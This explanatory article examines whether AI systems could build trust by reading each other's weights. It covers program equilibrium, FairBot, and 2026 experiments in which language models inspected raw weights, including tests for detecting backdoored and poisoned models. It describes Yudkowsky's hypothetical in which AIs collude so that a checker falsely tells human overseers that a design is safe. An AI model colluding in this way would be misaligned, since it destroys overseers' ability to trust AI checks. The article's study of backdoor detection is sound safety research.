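# Reading another AI's goals from its weights as a basis for trust between AIs

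## Why AIs might trust each other by inspection

Mutual inspection is a proposed way for two artificial intelligence (AI) systems to establish trust. Each system gives the other a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and studies the copy it receives to work out the other's goals. If both find those goals acceptable, they cooperate. The idea grew out of game theory and speculation about AIs far more capable than today's. Much of the writing about it treats it as a danger, because AIs that can verify each other's goals could make agreements that exclude humans. It also has a benign use, since AIs acting for rival companies or governments will need some reason to believe each other's promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AIs interact, lists collusion among the possible failures,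 and mutual simulation and transparency among the research directions that might help with commitment and trust.

### Weights, and what it means to see them

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A network takes in numbers, such as text coded as numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and puts out other numbers, which ordinary software turns back into text. For example, one unit in a network might multiply its first input by 2 and its second by −1, then add the results. The 2 and the −1 are weights, and they stay the same for every input. If the inputs are 5 and 4, the unit produces 6. That 6 is an activation, a value that exists only while the network processes that input. A large language model has billions of weights, which are not set by hand.

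A training algorithm sets a network's weights. It starts with random values, runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from what the developers wanted, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a small, specific set of examples. A developer might use it to make a general model better at legal work, or to make it refuse certain requests. Developers write the training procedure, but no one writes down the finished network's aims, and if it has any, they are somewhere in the weights.

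An outsider can have black-box or white-box access to an AI. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers, as a paying customer does. White-box access means holding the weights, so that the outsider can run the network in private, record its activations, and alter a weight to see what changes. In mutual inspection, two AIs have white-box access to each other.

### Programs that read each other

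The argument that inspection could produce trust comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting either way. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because a player who has promised still gets more by defecting.

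In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed one thing about the game by having each player write a program instead of choosing a move. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it outputs a move. He took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Suppose both players submit this program: if the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

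1. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
2. Player 2 thinks of switching to a program that simply defects, hoping for 5. But the new text differs from player 1's, so player 1's program defects as well, and player 2 gets 1.
3. A cunning program does no better than a crude one. Any change to the text breaks the match, player 1's program then defects, and the most that anyone can earn against a defector is 1.
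4. Since 1 is less than 3, player 2 stays put. Player 1 faces the same sum and stays put too.

Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. The equilibrium holds because each player's move depends on the program the other submitted, so a player cannot cheat without showing the other a different program.

Readable programs make cooperation possible but not inevitable. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against an opponent that defects regardless. Tennenholtz also proved more generally that a program equilibrium can deliver any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other set out to punish it, which is 1 in this game. In one such equilibrium, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the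 time, which gives player 1 an average of 1.5 and player 2 an average of 4. Player 1 accepts this because it would get only 1 by refusing. Reading each other's programs makes a deal enforceable but doesn't settle which deal to make, so two AIs with perfect insight into each other could still haggle or threaten.

Requiring an exact copy is also far too strict. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program can turn cooperation into defection, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots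 cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, and if the logic they rely on is sound, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two copies of FairBot will cooperate, even though each first needs a proof that the other will. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the conditional holds because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of P, and so P follows. Later work has looked for other robust designs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so two opponents that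 act alike get the same treatment even if their code differs.

All of these programs are short, and their behaviour can be read from their text. The exact-copy test also works for neural networks, because two AIs can compare their weights number by number without understanding any of them. Copies of one model could recognise each other this way, and a contributor to the forum discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* remarks that if AI progress were very fast, the AIs might be basically the same system or close branches of it. But a little fine-tuning changes the weights, and the test then fails for the same trivial reason as it does with the stray comment. Two AIs of different origin need a way to work out each other's behaviour from the weights, as FairBot does from a program's text. Nobody knows how to prove statements like "this system will cooperate with me" about a large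 network.

### From toy programs to superintelligence

The claim that real AIs might do this began with the computer engineer Wei Dai, who raised the matter on a mailing list about future AI. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, but then they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, but then they continually have to get managers to act in the owners' interest. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this last problem by jointly building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, checking it during construction, and handing over everything they own to it. He thought this "much easier than proving or verifying what source code an existing AI is running".

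Merging avoids the problem only if the builders know how to give an AI a goal of their choosing. If they can only make the third AI by training a network, the two parent AIs still have to determine its goals from its weights. They would at least have observed the training, which an outsider would not have.

In his 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge their goals would not need laws. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that capable machines would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law would protect human property. Dai also saw a problem for safety research. An AI that allows humans to shut it down or alter it probably could not merge with one that does not, so the cautious design would be at a competitive disadvantage.

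The best-known version of the claim is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, published in 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In one item, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, each with a different goal. He expects them to cooperate with each other and not with humanity, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. In the next item, he argues against relying on AIs to check each other's work for safety. Suppose an AI whose hidden goal is to make staples designs a piece of nanotechnology, and an AI whose hidden goal is to make paperclips checks the design. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to tell its human overseers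 that the design is safe, whether or not it is.

The designer in this story never learns what the checker wants. The checker has to verify only one commitment, which requires much less than reading all of the designer's goals but is still difficult. A few items earlier in the same document, Yudkowsky calls networks "giant inscrutable matrices" and says that nobody has any idea what goes on inside them. That is consistent with the checker verifying a commitment only if a superintelligent inspector can read what human researchers cannot, or if the AIs of that period are no longer inscrutable matrices. Yudkowsky asserts that the checker would have this ability but does not show where it would come from.

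Supporters tend to rely on the AIs' general intelligence to fill the gap. One answer in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* is that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles, by solving interpretability (the problem of explaining a network's behaviour from its inner workings) or in some other way. This assumes what is in dispute, because intelligence can overcome some obstacles but the answer doesn't show that it can overcome this one.

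AIs might also form alliances without being able to read each other's goals. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes a world with many AIs of similar ability, and the idea of keeping them in check by playing them off against each other. The reasoning is that AIs whose goals clash with humanity's probably have goals that clash with one another's too. But rivals can still join forces against a third party when each expects to gain, whether or not either can verify what the other wants. If inspection turned out to be impossible, that would remove one reason to worry about AIs ganging up, but others would remain.

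### The doubters

George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking the locks on phones and game consoles, took the other side in a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2023. The security argument for his side is that an AI that gains from being trusted has every reason to send false code, and an AI that sends its true code shows a rival where to attack. A common origin doesn't solve the problem, because a system that has only the model's file can claim to be a copy of the same model and even recite individual weights. One listener paraphrased the likely outcome as ten AIs uniting against the humans and swearing never to betray each other, then nine of them uniting against the tenth with the same oath, and so on.

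Listeners on Yudkowsky's side suggested that the AIs could avoid revealing themselves by each writing a small, readable negotiating program. The two programs could meet in a closed environment that reports only the result, much as in Tennenholtz's game. This avoids the security risk and the opacity, but it does not ensure that either AI will honour the result. An AI that plans to cheat can send a negotiator that knows nothing of the plan, accept the concessions, and defect later. To rule that out, somebody has to inspect the AI itself, which brings back both problems.

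Users of the forum LessWrong, where much of this argument takes place, have asked how an AI could be convinced that the code another AI shares with it is the code that AI is running now, or will run next year. One user replied that this is an empirical fact like any other, which an AI could in principle establish by attaching instruments to the other's processor and reading out its memory. The same user called the general problem hard and unsolved.

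The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) raises a different objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but thinks that reasoning about each other's code is unlikely to matter much for early cooperation between AIs. Early systems will probably be messy, so an AI that wants to understand one will have to watch its behaviour and use the same kinds of tools and reasoning as a human researcher. On this view, AIs will at first be able to read each other only about as well as interpretability research allows anyone to read them. Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about that research, so he is not claiming that inspection will fail.

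He also doubts that checks between AIs depend on the AIs' preferences. Developers can train many candidate checkers and keep the ones that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. This selects against checkers that stay quiet to honour a bargain. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the AIs can cooperate and this selection fails.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both coauthored the paper by Barasz and colleagues, so they agree on the theorem. They disagree about whether it will apply to the first dangerous AIs. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky applies long-run considerations to the near future. His objection is limited to early AIs, and he does not claim that AIs will never read each other's code.

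Joey Marcellino, writing on LessWrong, doubts that superintelligences could prove things about each other's source code, as some people suggest. He argues that the "source code" will probably be a neural network, which does not lend itself to formal proof, and that it is not at all clear the computation is feasible. Someone replied with a guess that this might not be true of superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs rapidly design better AIs. The guess is reasonable, since an AI able to redesign itself might choose an architecture that it can analyse. But it concerns AIs that do not exist, and Marcellino's doubt still applies to any AI that is a trained network.

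A better reply is that the counterpart may want the inspection to succeed. The inspection then only has to make hiding goals harder than being honest about them. An AI that would gain from being trusted could simplify itself, hand over notes on its own workings, or delegate the task to a more readable successor. How far this goes depends on whether the inspector can tell a cooperative counterpart from one pretending to be cooperative, and on how much anyone can read from weights at all. There was little evidence on the second question until 2026, when experimenters began giving language models raw weights and asking what they could tell from them.

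### The argument as five premises

For two neural networks to trust each other, someone has to establish five separate claims, all of which the rules guarantee in Tennenholtz's game.

1. The counterpart has goals, and its weights fix them. In the game the text of a program settles its move completely. A deployed AI also has instructions, stored memories and surrounding software, any of which might shape what it pursues, and it may have nothing as tidy as a goal.
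2. An inspector can read those goals from the weights. The reading has to be sharp enough to separate trustworthy counterparts from treacherous ones that resemble them. If the inspector would give both the same even odds, a counterpart gains nothing by being trustworthy, and the mechanism that kept player 2 honest is gone. (Whether the inspector could make do with less than a full account of the goals, as the paperclip-maker does with its one verified commitment, is a further matter.)
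3. The disclosed weights are the ones running. Tennenholtz's computer runs the very file that it shows to the other player. Two AIs on separate hardware have no such computer between them.
4. What the inspector reads will still hold later. The game lasts one move. An agreement between AIs might have to last for years, through further training, new information and a change in which of them is the stronger.
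5. Disclosure is worth its cost. Reading a program in the game is free and harms nobody. An AI that gives away its weights gives a possible enemy a working copy of itself, to run, study and attack for as long as the enemy likes.

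## What it would mean to find a goal in a network's weights

An inspector has to know what counts as a goal before it can find the counterpart's goals. People use "goal" to mean at least three things, and an inspector would look for each in a different way.

A represented goal is something inside the system that stands for an outcome, or ranks several, and that the system uses to choose what to do. An inspector has to locate it and show that changing it changes what the system pursues. The typical mistake is to pick out a part that correlates with the system's choices but that nothing else in the network uses.

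A disposition is a stable tendency to bring about some result, whatever the mechanism. Water tends to run downhill without having a goal, so a disposition should count as a goal only if the system also reaches the result by another route when something blocks the usual one. The inspector has to establish which result the system brings about and in what range of circumstances. It errs if it assumes that a tendency it saw in the tested circumstances holds everywhere.

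An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. The observer assumes the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that this definition is pragmatic and sets aside whether the object really has beliefs. On this view, the inspector has nothing further to look for in the weights, and its only possible error is a bad prediction. Dennett did not think this made goals imaginary. In a passage reprinted in *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can calculate humanity's future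 from physics alone, and says they would still miss real patterns in human behaviour.

A goal also differs from an intention, which is a plan the system holds now. A chess player whose goal is to win may intend to bring out a bishop, then drop that plan a move later. In a network, an intention would show up in the activations, so an inspector would have to run the network on some input to see it.

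A goal also differs from the reward used in training, which is a score that the training procedure calculates and uses to adjust the weights. The network can end up with preferences that the reward didn't specify. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) describes training three simple agents to cover three landmarks. The agents shared a reward that was highest when each landmark had an agent near it and no agents collided. The reward didn't depend on which agent went to which landmark, but in one run, one agent took the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes. An inspector who knew only the reward formula would not have expected this. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that the scoring model developers build from human feedback does not represent a language model's own values.

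### Thermostats and chess engines

A thermostat has an attributed goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* says that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be 65. It also has a minimal represented goal, the setting on its dial, since turning the dial changes its target temperature. Its disposition is only to turn the heating on when the sensor is below 65 degrees. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes, so an inspector that reported "it keeps the room at 65" would be wrong.

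The same commentary proposes a "unity condition" for when talk of wants is justified. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The animal's desire for food unites them. A single switch explains everything a thermostat does, so by this test, saying that it wants something adds nothing to the explanation.

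With an old-fashioned chess engine, an inspector can read the represented goal in the code. Suppose the programmer wrote a function that gives 9 points for a queen, 3 for a knight and 1 for a pawn, and the engine looks six moves ahead for the best total. The inspector can confirm its reading by raising the knight's value to 20 and checking that the engine now tries much harder to keep its knights. Because the function counts only pieces, the engine will take a queen even if that gets it checkmated eight moves later. Assuming that the engine wants to win would predict most of its moves but not this one, whereas the scoring function predicts them all.

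### A plan inside a Sokoban player

A trained policy is a network that takes in a situation and outputs an action. It has no scoring function to read, and whether something inside it does the same job is an empirical question. Some of the best evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

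In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They tested this in three steps.

1. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations. For each square, the probes had to predict from which side the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used the agent's activations did far better than probes that used only the picture of the board, so the agent's future route was already present inside it.
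2. They watched these routes develop. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that would not work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its plans improved with the extra computation.
3. They changed the plans. In levels with a short way and a long way, they added to the activations the pattern that the probes associated with never using the squares on the short way, along with the pattern for setting off on the long way. At the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the long way and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random patterns of similar size (though the random results varied widely). For the route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker at the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

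The third step matters most because it rules out the possibility that the researchers found something the network doesn't use. The probes show the agent's intentions about where to move the boxes, but nobody located the part of the network that makes it want boxes on targets, if there is one. The agent still finished the puzzle after the researchers changed its route, as one would expect if it were disposed to get the boxes onto the targets.

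An inspector of an unfamiliar AI would also have a harder job than Bush and colleagues, who knew the rules of Sokoban, guessed which concepts a planner would need, and trained their probes on 3,000 episodes of the agent's play. The unfamiliar AI might want anything, so the inspector would start without a list of concepts to probe for. Bush and colleagues also describe it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

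### What a language model prefers

A further problem is that a language model can play many characters. The same weights can produce a helpful assistant, a villain in a story or a shrewd negotiator, depending on the text that comes before. If the goals belong to the characters, the inspector has to find out which character will appear under the conditions of the deal. It would be a mistake to report the assistant's answers as the goals of the weights. Even ordinary changes of role can matter. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five language models judge job applicants' cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The change of role significantly shifted the ratings on three of the six cultural traits measured. The order of the options can also change a model's choice, according to the survey of earlier work in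 *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026).

Mazeika and colleagues make the main case that language models nevertheless have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them, in both orders. They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with an average $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ to allow for wavering. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

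$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time. A model that answered at random would fit such a formula badly.

A utility function fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from activations, and in big models these predictions matched the preferences nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Some of the values were disturbing, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

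Khan and colleagues reran the comparison of countries on GPT-4o with and without a "no preference" option. Without that option, the model again favoured some countries, but when it could answer "no preference", it did so for every pair. They conclude that the answers result largely from how the question is asked. They tested only one model on one topic, and they averaged ratings where Mazeika and colleagues had fitted curves. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny any such preference when asked directly. So the two papers agree on much of what the model does, but disagree about which answer shows its values. The forced choice is informative to an inspector only if the model will face the same forced choice in the deal.

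Three follow-ups in 2026 tested whether the preferences extend beyond the original questions. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When each version was compared with the same outside alternative, the models' preference for it rose without a reversal in only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences. The test is strict, since one stray answer out of twenty can make a sequence fail, and the general trend was usually upward. Still, the result weakens the case for inferring a model's choice in one situation from its choice in a similar one.

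Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found fewer preference cycles in the more capable ones. The two results are compatible, because a model can rank a fixed list of tasks without contradiction and still respond erratically when someone rewrites the items. Wang and colleagues explicitly treat preferences as dispositions to choose. They found several with no obvious source in training, such as an aversion to work in real estate, though companies mostly don't publish the rewards they use. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found "substantial but imperfect" consistency in models' decisions.

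*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the most damaging result for the idea of a represented goal. The researchers fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since pieces written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons. The promised outcome did have some effect, because the prospect of funding something harmful made the work worse. The rankings predict what a model says when asked to choose, but there is no sign that the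 model uses them when it does other tasks.

### Forecasting a betrayal

The inspector may not need to know the counterpart's goals if it can predict what the counterpart will do in the situations a deal covers. It holds the weights, so it can set up each situation, run its copy and count the results, much as Dennett's Martians predict people without ascribing beliefs to them. This is a good argument for the routine parts of a deal. If two AIs agree to exchange a thousand similar pieces of work, the inspector can learn most of what it wants to know from a sample of the counterpart's work, whether the counterpart has a goal or a habit.

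The deal may depend on a situation that has never occurred, the first real opportunity to gain by betraying the inspector. Suppose one counterpart keeps its agreements, and another keeps them unless it would gain by breaking them. The two behave identically whenever cheating would gain them nothing. Each such observation is equally likely from either, so an inspector that starts with even odds still has even odds after a million of them.

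The inspector can simulate an opportunity for betrayal, since the weights and the surrounding software fix the probability of each response to any input it can write down. But it doesn't know how to describe the real opportunity, which will depend on things that neither side knows yet, such as which of them has become stronger and what the counterpart has in its memory by then. The counterpart may also notice that it is being tested. Adding "no preference" to a list of answers was enough to overturn GPT-4o's apparent ranking of countries, so the counterpart may behave differently in the real situation even if the test looks similar.

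Matiisen and colleagues' landmark agents show on a small scale how such a forecast fails. After training, the researchers paired each agent with two new partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. Someone who knew the reward and had watched the original team succeed might have said that each agent aims to cover whichever landmark the others leave. With agent 3, the new team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the free one was agent 3's favourite, but in only 5% and 2% when it was one of the other two. None of the agents was betraying its partners, and anyone who checked which landmarks each agent went to could have seen the lopsided habits. A counterpart that had never had a chance to gain by cheating would leave no such clue in its behaviour.

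To predict how a model will behave in a situation unlike any on record, the inspector needs to know what produces its behavior. Someone who has read the chess engine's scoring function can predict the fatal queen capture in a position that nobody has ever played. The closest thing to such a function in a language model is the ranking that Mazeika and colleagues decoded from activations. But Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives little reason to expect such a ranking to determine what the model does when it has the opportunity to act on it.

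## What current models can read from raw weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in the style of a research paper. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, the raw weights of other networks and asked what those networks did. Astra often answered correctly. Specialised methods that treat weights as data already existed, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reviewed them in March. But Astra is a general-purpose model, and as far as outsiders can tell, nobody set out to give it this ability. Over the next few days, other groups repeated, extended and criticised the experiments.

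Experimenters gave the reading model very different tools, so the results are easy to misread. Some supplied the weights only as text, so the model had to do any arithmetic in its own reasoning. Others let it write code that computes with the weights, and some of these also let it run the network. A few withheld the weights and allowed only queries. An AI inspecting a counterpart would have the weights, code and a copy to run, so a failure with weights as text is only weak evidence against mutual inspection. The text-only tests still matter, because an AI that has behaved well so far could still betray its counterpart later, and its weights might contain signs of this that its behaviour doesn't show.

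### Naming the game

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports eight experiments by the MIT group, on networks ranging from about 17,000 weights up to language models. In one of them, each network had learned to play a simple video game on a 10×10 grid, and Astra received the weights as text and named the game. The prompt also explained which inputs marked the player's piece, moving objects, obstacles and targets that bring a reward, as Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. An inspector would get no such labels from an unfamiliar AI, and a large part of the inspector's task is to find out what that AI treats as a reward.

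Another experiment tested for something closer to a goal, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Astra compared pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, and tried to pick out the sycophantic one in each pair. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could see attention patterns on prompts it had written. An attention pattern records which earlier words a model draws on as it processes each new one. These patterns are activations, so Astra identified the sycophantic models from what happened inside them as they ran.

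Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated several of the experiments in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. Given the weights as text, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts, three for each of four networks. The researchers then shuffled the numbers within each matrix, which moved the values without changing them, and both models' accuracy fell to chance. So the models were using the arrangement of the weights, not just guessing from the size of the network or the list of likely games.

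The ability to read raw weights is new. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. Smaller models have a little of this ability too. The programmer Simon Willison reported getting Qwen 3.8 27B to solve one of the MIT examples on his laptop (Willison, 2026). When Goworek and colleagues gave the same model 132 attempts, it got 50 right, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled, so a single success is weak evidence of a reliable skill.

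### Where the answers come from

Most of what Astra reads in a game network is in the first layer, because of how training works. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always 0 never changes. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom row, so the inputs for "the player's piece is here" are 0 for every square in the other nine rows. The weights on those inputs keep their small random starting values, while the weights for the bottom row grow. Colouring each square by the size of its weights therefore produces a picture of the paddle's row. Sean Goedecke, one of the early critics of the MIT post, drew such pictures with a few lines of ordinary code, and a person can recognise the game from them.

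To test whether Astra could read more than this picture, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and again showed Astra only the weights as text.

- In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to one and hits it by choosing to do nothing for a turn. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it thought that the player collected a mole by stepping on it, and it took the whacking action for one that the player avoids.
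- In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the descent, the moving hazards and the moving target on the bottom row, called the game Frogger each time, and never noticed that the ship was firing the hazards.
- In the third, the player moves along the middle row and fires up and down. In one run out of three, Astra reasoned that since the player never leaves its row and yet has strong weights for "up" and "down", those actions must do something else, and it guessed that they were shots. In the other two it took the targets for things to catch.

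The shooting-gallery run is the best sign in these tests that Astra can infer behavior from weights, though Astra gave its answer only 64% confidence. The Whac-A-Mole result is more worrying for an inspector because Astra identified the training setting correctly but got the decisive action backwards. An inspector that made the same mistake could trust a counterpart it should distrust.

Ahmed removed the helpful labels and gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers (about 125,000 weights) as text, with no tools or output names. Two of the networks had learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, and Opus identified the collection with 90% and 92% confidence. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Opus still found one group of four outputs and another of six, but it assigned names in CIFAR-10's standard order, and all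 nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. When Opus was given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described photographs of animals and labelled the output for trees "frog".

The reader model's arithmetic was often good. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It made mistakes when it had to identify what the numbers represented, guessing the best-known dataset with a similar shape. Ahmed tested only one reader model on one kind of network, and ran most conditions once. Still, an AI with an unusual goal would be in the same position as the satellite classifier. If the inspector fills gaps with the most familiar answer, it will tend to report an ordinary helpful assistant.

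### Poisoned models

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could identify a language model with a backdoor, a behaviour built into a network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained two models of 190 million weights each and poisoned one with examples that taught it to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could open the weight files but could not run code or either model. The researchers told it that one of the two was poisoned and asked which.

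They then tried adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. Two were harmless. One made the model talk as if to a child, and the other made it gloomy and reluctant. Of the two malicious adapters, one made the model lie constantly and the other made it run a scam. In the last test, the bad adapter had a backdoor that made the model either insert malicious links or refuse all help. The right-hand column of the table gives the chance of doing at least as well by tossing a coin each time.

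| Astra had to choose between | Correct | By coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| a clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| a clean model and one poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| a harmless adapter and a malicious one | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| a harmless adapter and a backdoored one, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| the same, with more reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

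The perfect score came from a side effect of the poisoning. A language model has a separate row of weights for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, including a few reserved entries that ordinary text almost never contains. In the clean model, the rows for those entries looked untouched. In the poisoned model, training had changed them because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra noticed this every time but wrongly concluded that the reserved entries were the trigger. An attacker who made the gibberish out of common words would probably not have left this trace.

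Poisoning a model after training leaves less to notice, because it makes only small changes spread over all the weights. Astra mostly concluded, incorrectly, that someone had taught the poisoned model to stop writing early. With the adapters, Astra judged largely by which layers had the biggest weights. That was enough to beat chance on four adapters, but the pattern may be specific to those four. Astra never described what a malicious adapter did, and in the 64 attempts on backdoored adapters, it never found the keyword or the behaviour.

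Astra also had a harmless model or adapter to compare with the bad one, and the information that one of the pair was bad. An inspector that receives one set of weights from a counterpart would have neither, so it would have to determine whether anything is wrong.

### Networks that can be read exactly

The most complete reading so far is of a network whose weights Astra wrote directly, without training. The MIT group had asked Astra to write the weights of a Breakout player number by number, and the resulting network played well. In their replication, Goworek and colleagues had Astra write another such network, then asked Astra and Opus 5.5 each to translate its weights into a Python program, working separately. The two models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tried.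 The translation took Opus about six minutes and Astra about four.

Such a network is easy to translate because it started as a program. In the Breakout player from the MIT post, for example, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 first-layer units do anything. In the network that the models translated, one pair of units registers the ball's direction. Another four work out its landing column, and the second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. That network's decisive weights are between 200 and 1,000. A unit that multiplies an input of 0 or 1 by 500 can only get 0 or 500, so it works like an "if" in ordinary code, and a reader can write it as one.

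Goworek and colleagues tested decompilation only on networks that language models had written. Some of these networks played badly, and the translations reproduced their mistakes too. Nobody has shown how well the method would work on a trained network, and nothing in training makes a network as tidy as the written ones. In a Breakout player that learned by trial and error, nearly every weight is nonzero and a typical one is about 0.08. Each first-layer unit adds up small contributions from as many as 600 inputs, and each move depends on many units at once. A short list of rules could approximate such a network, but it would be unlikely to match it in every position.

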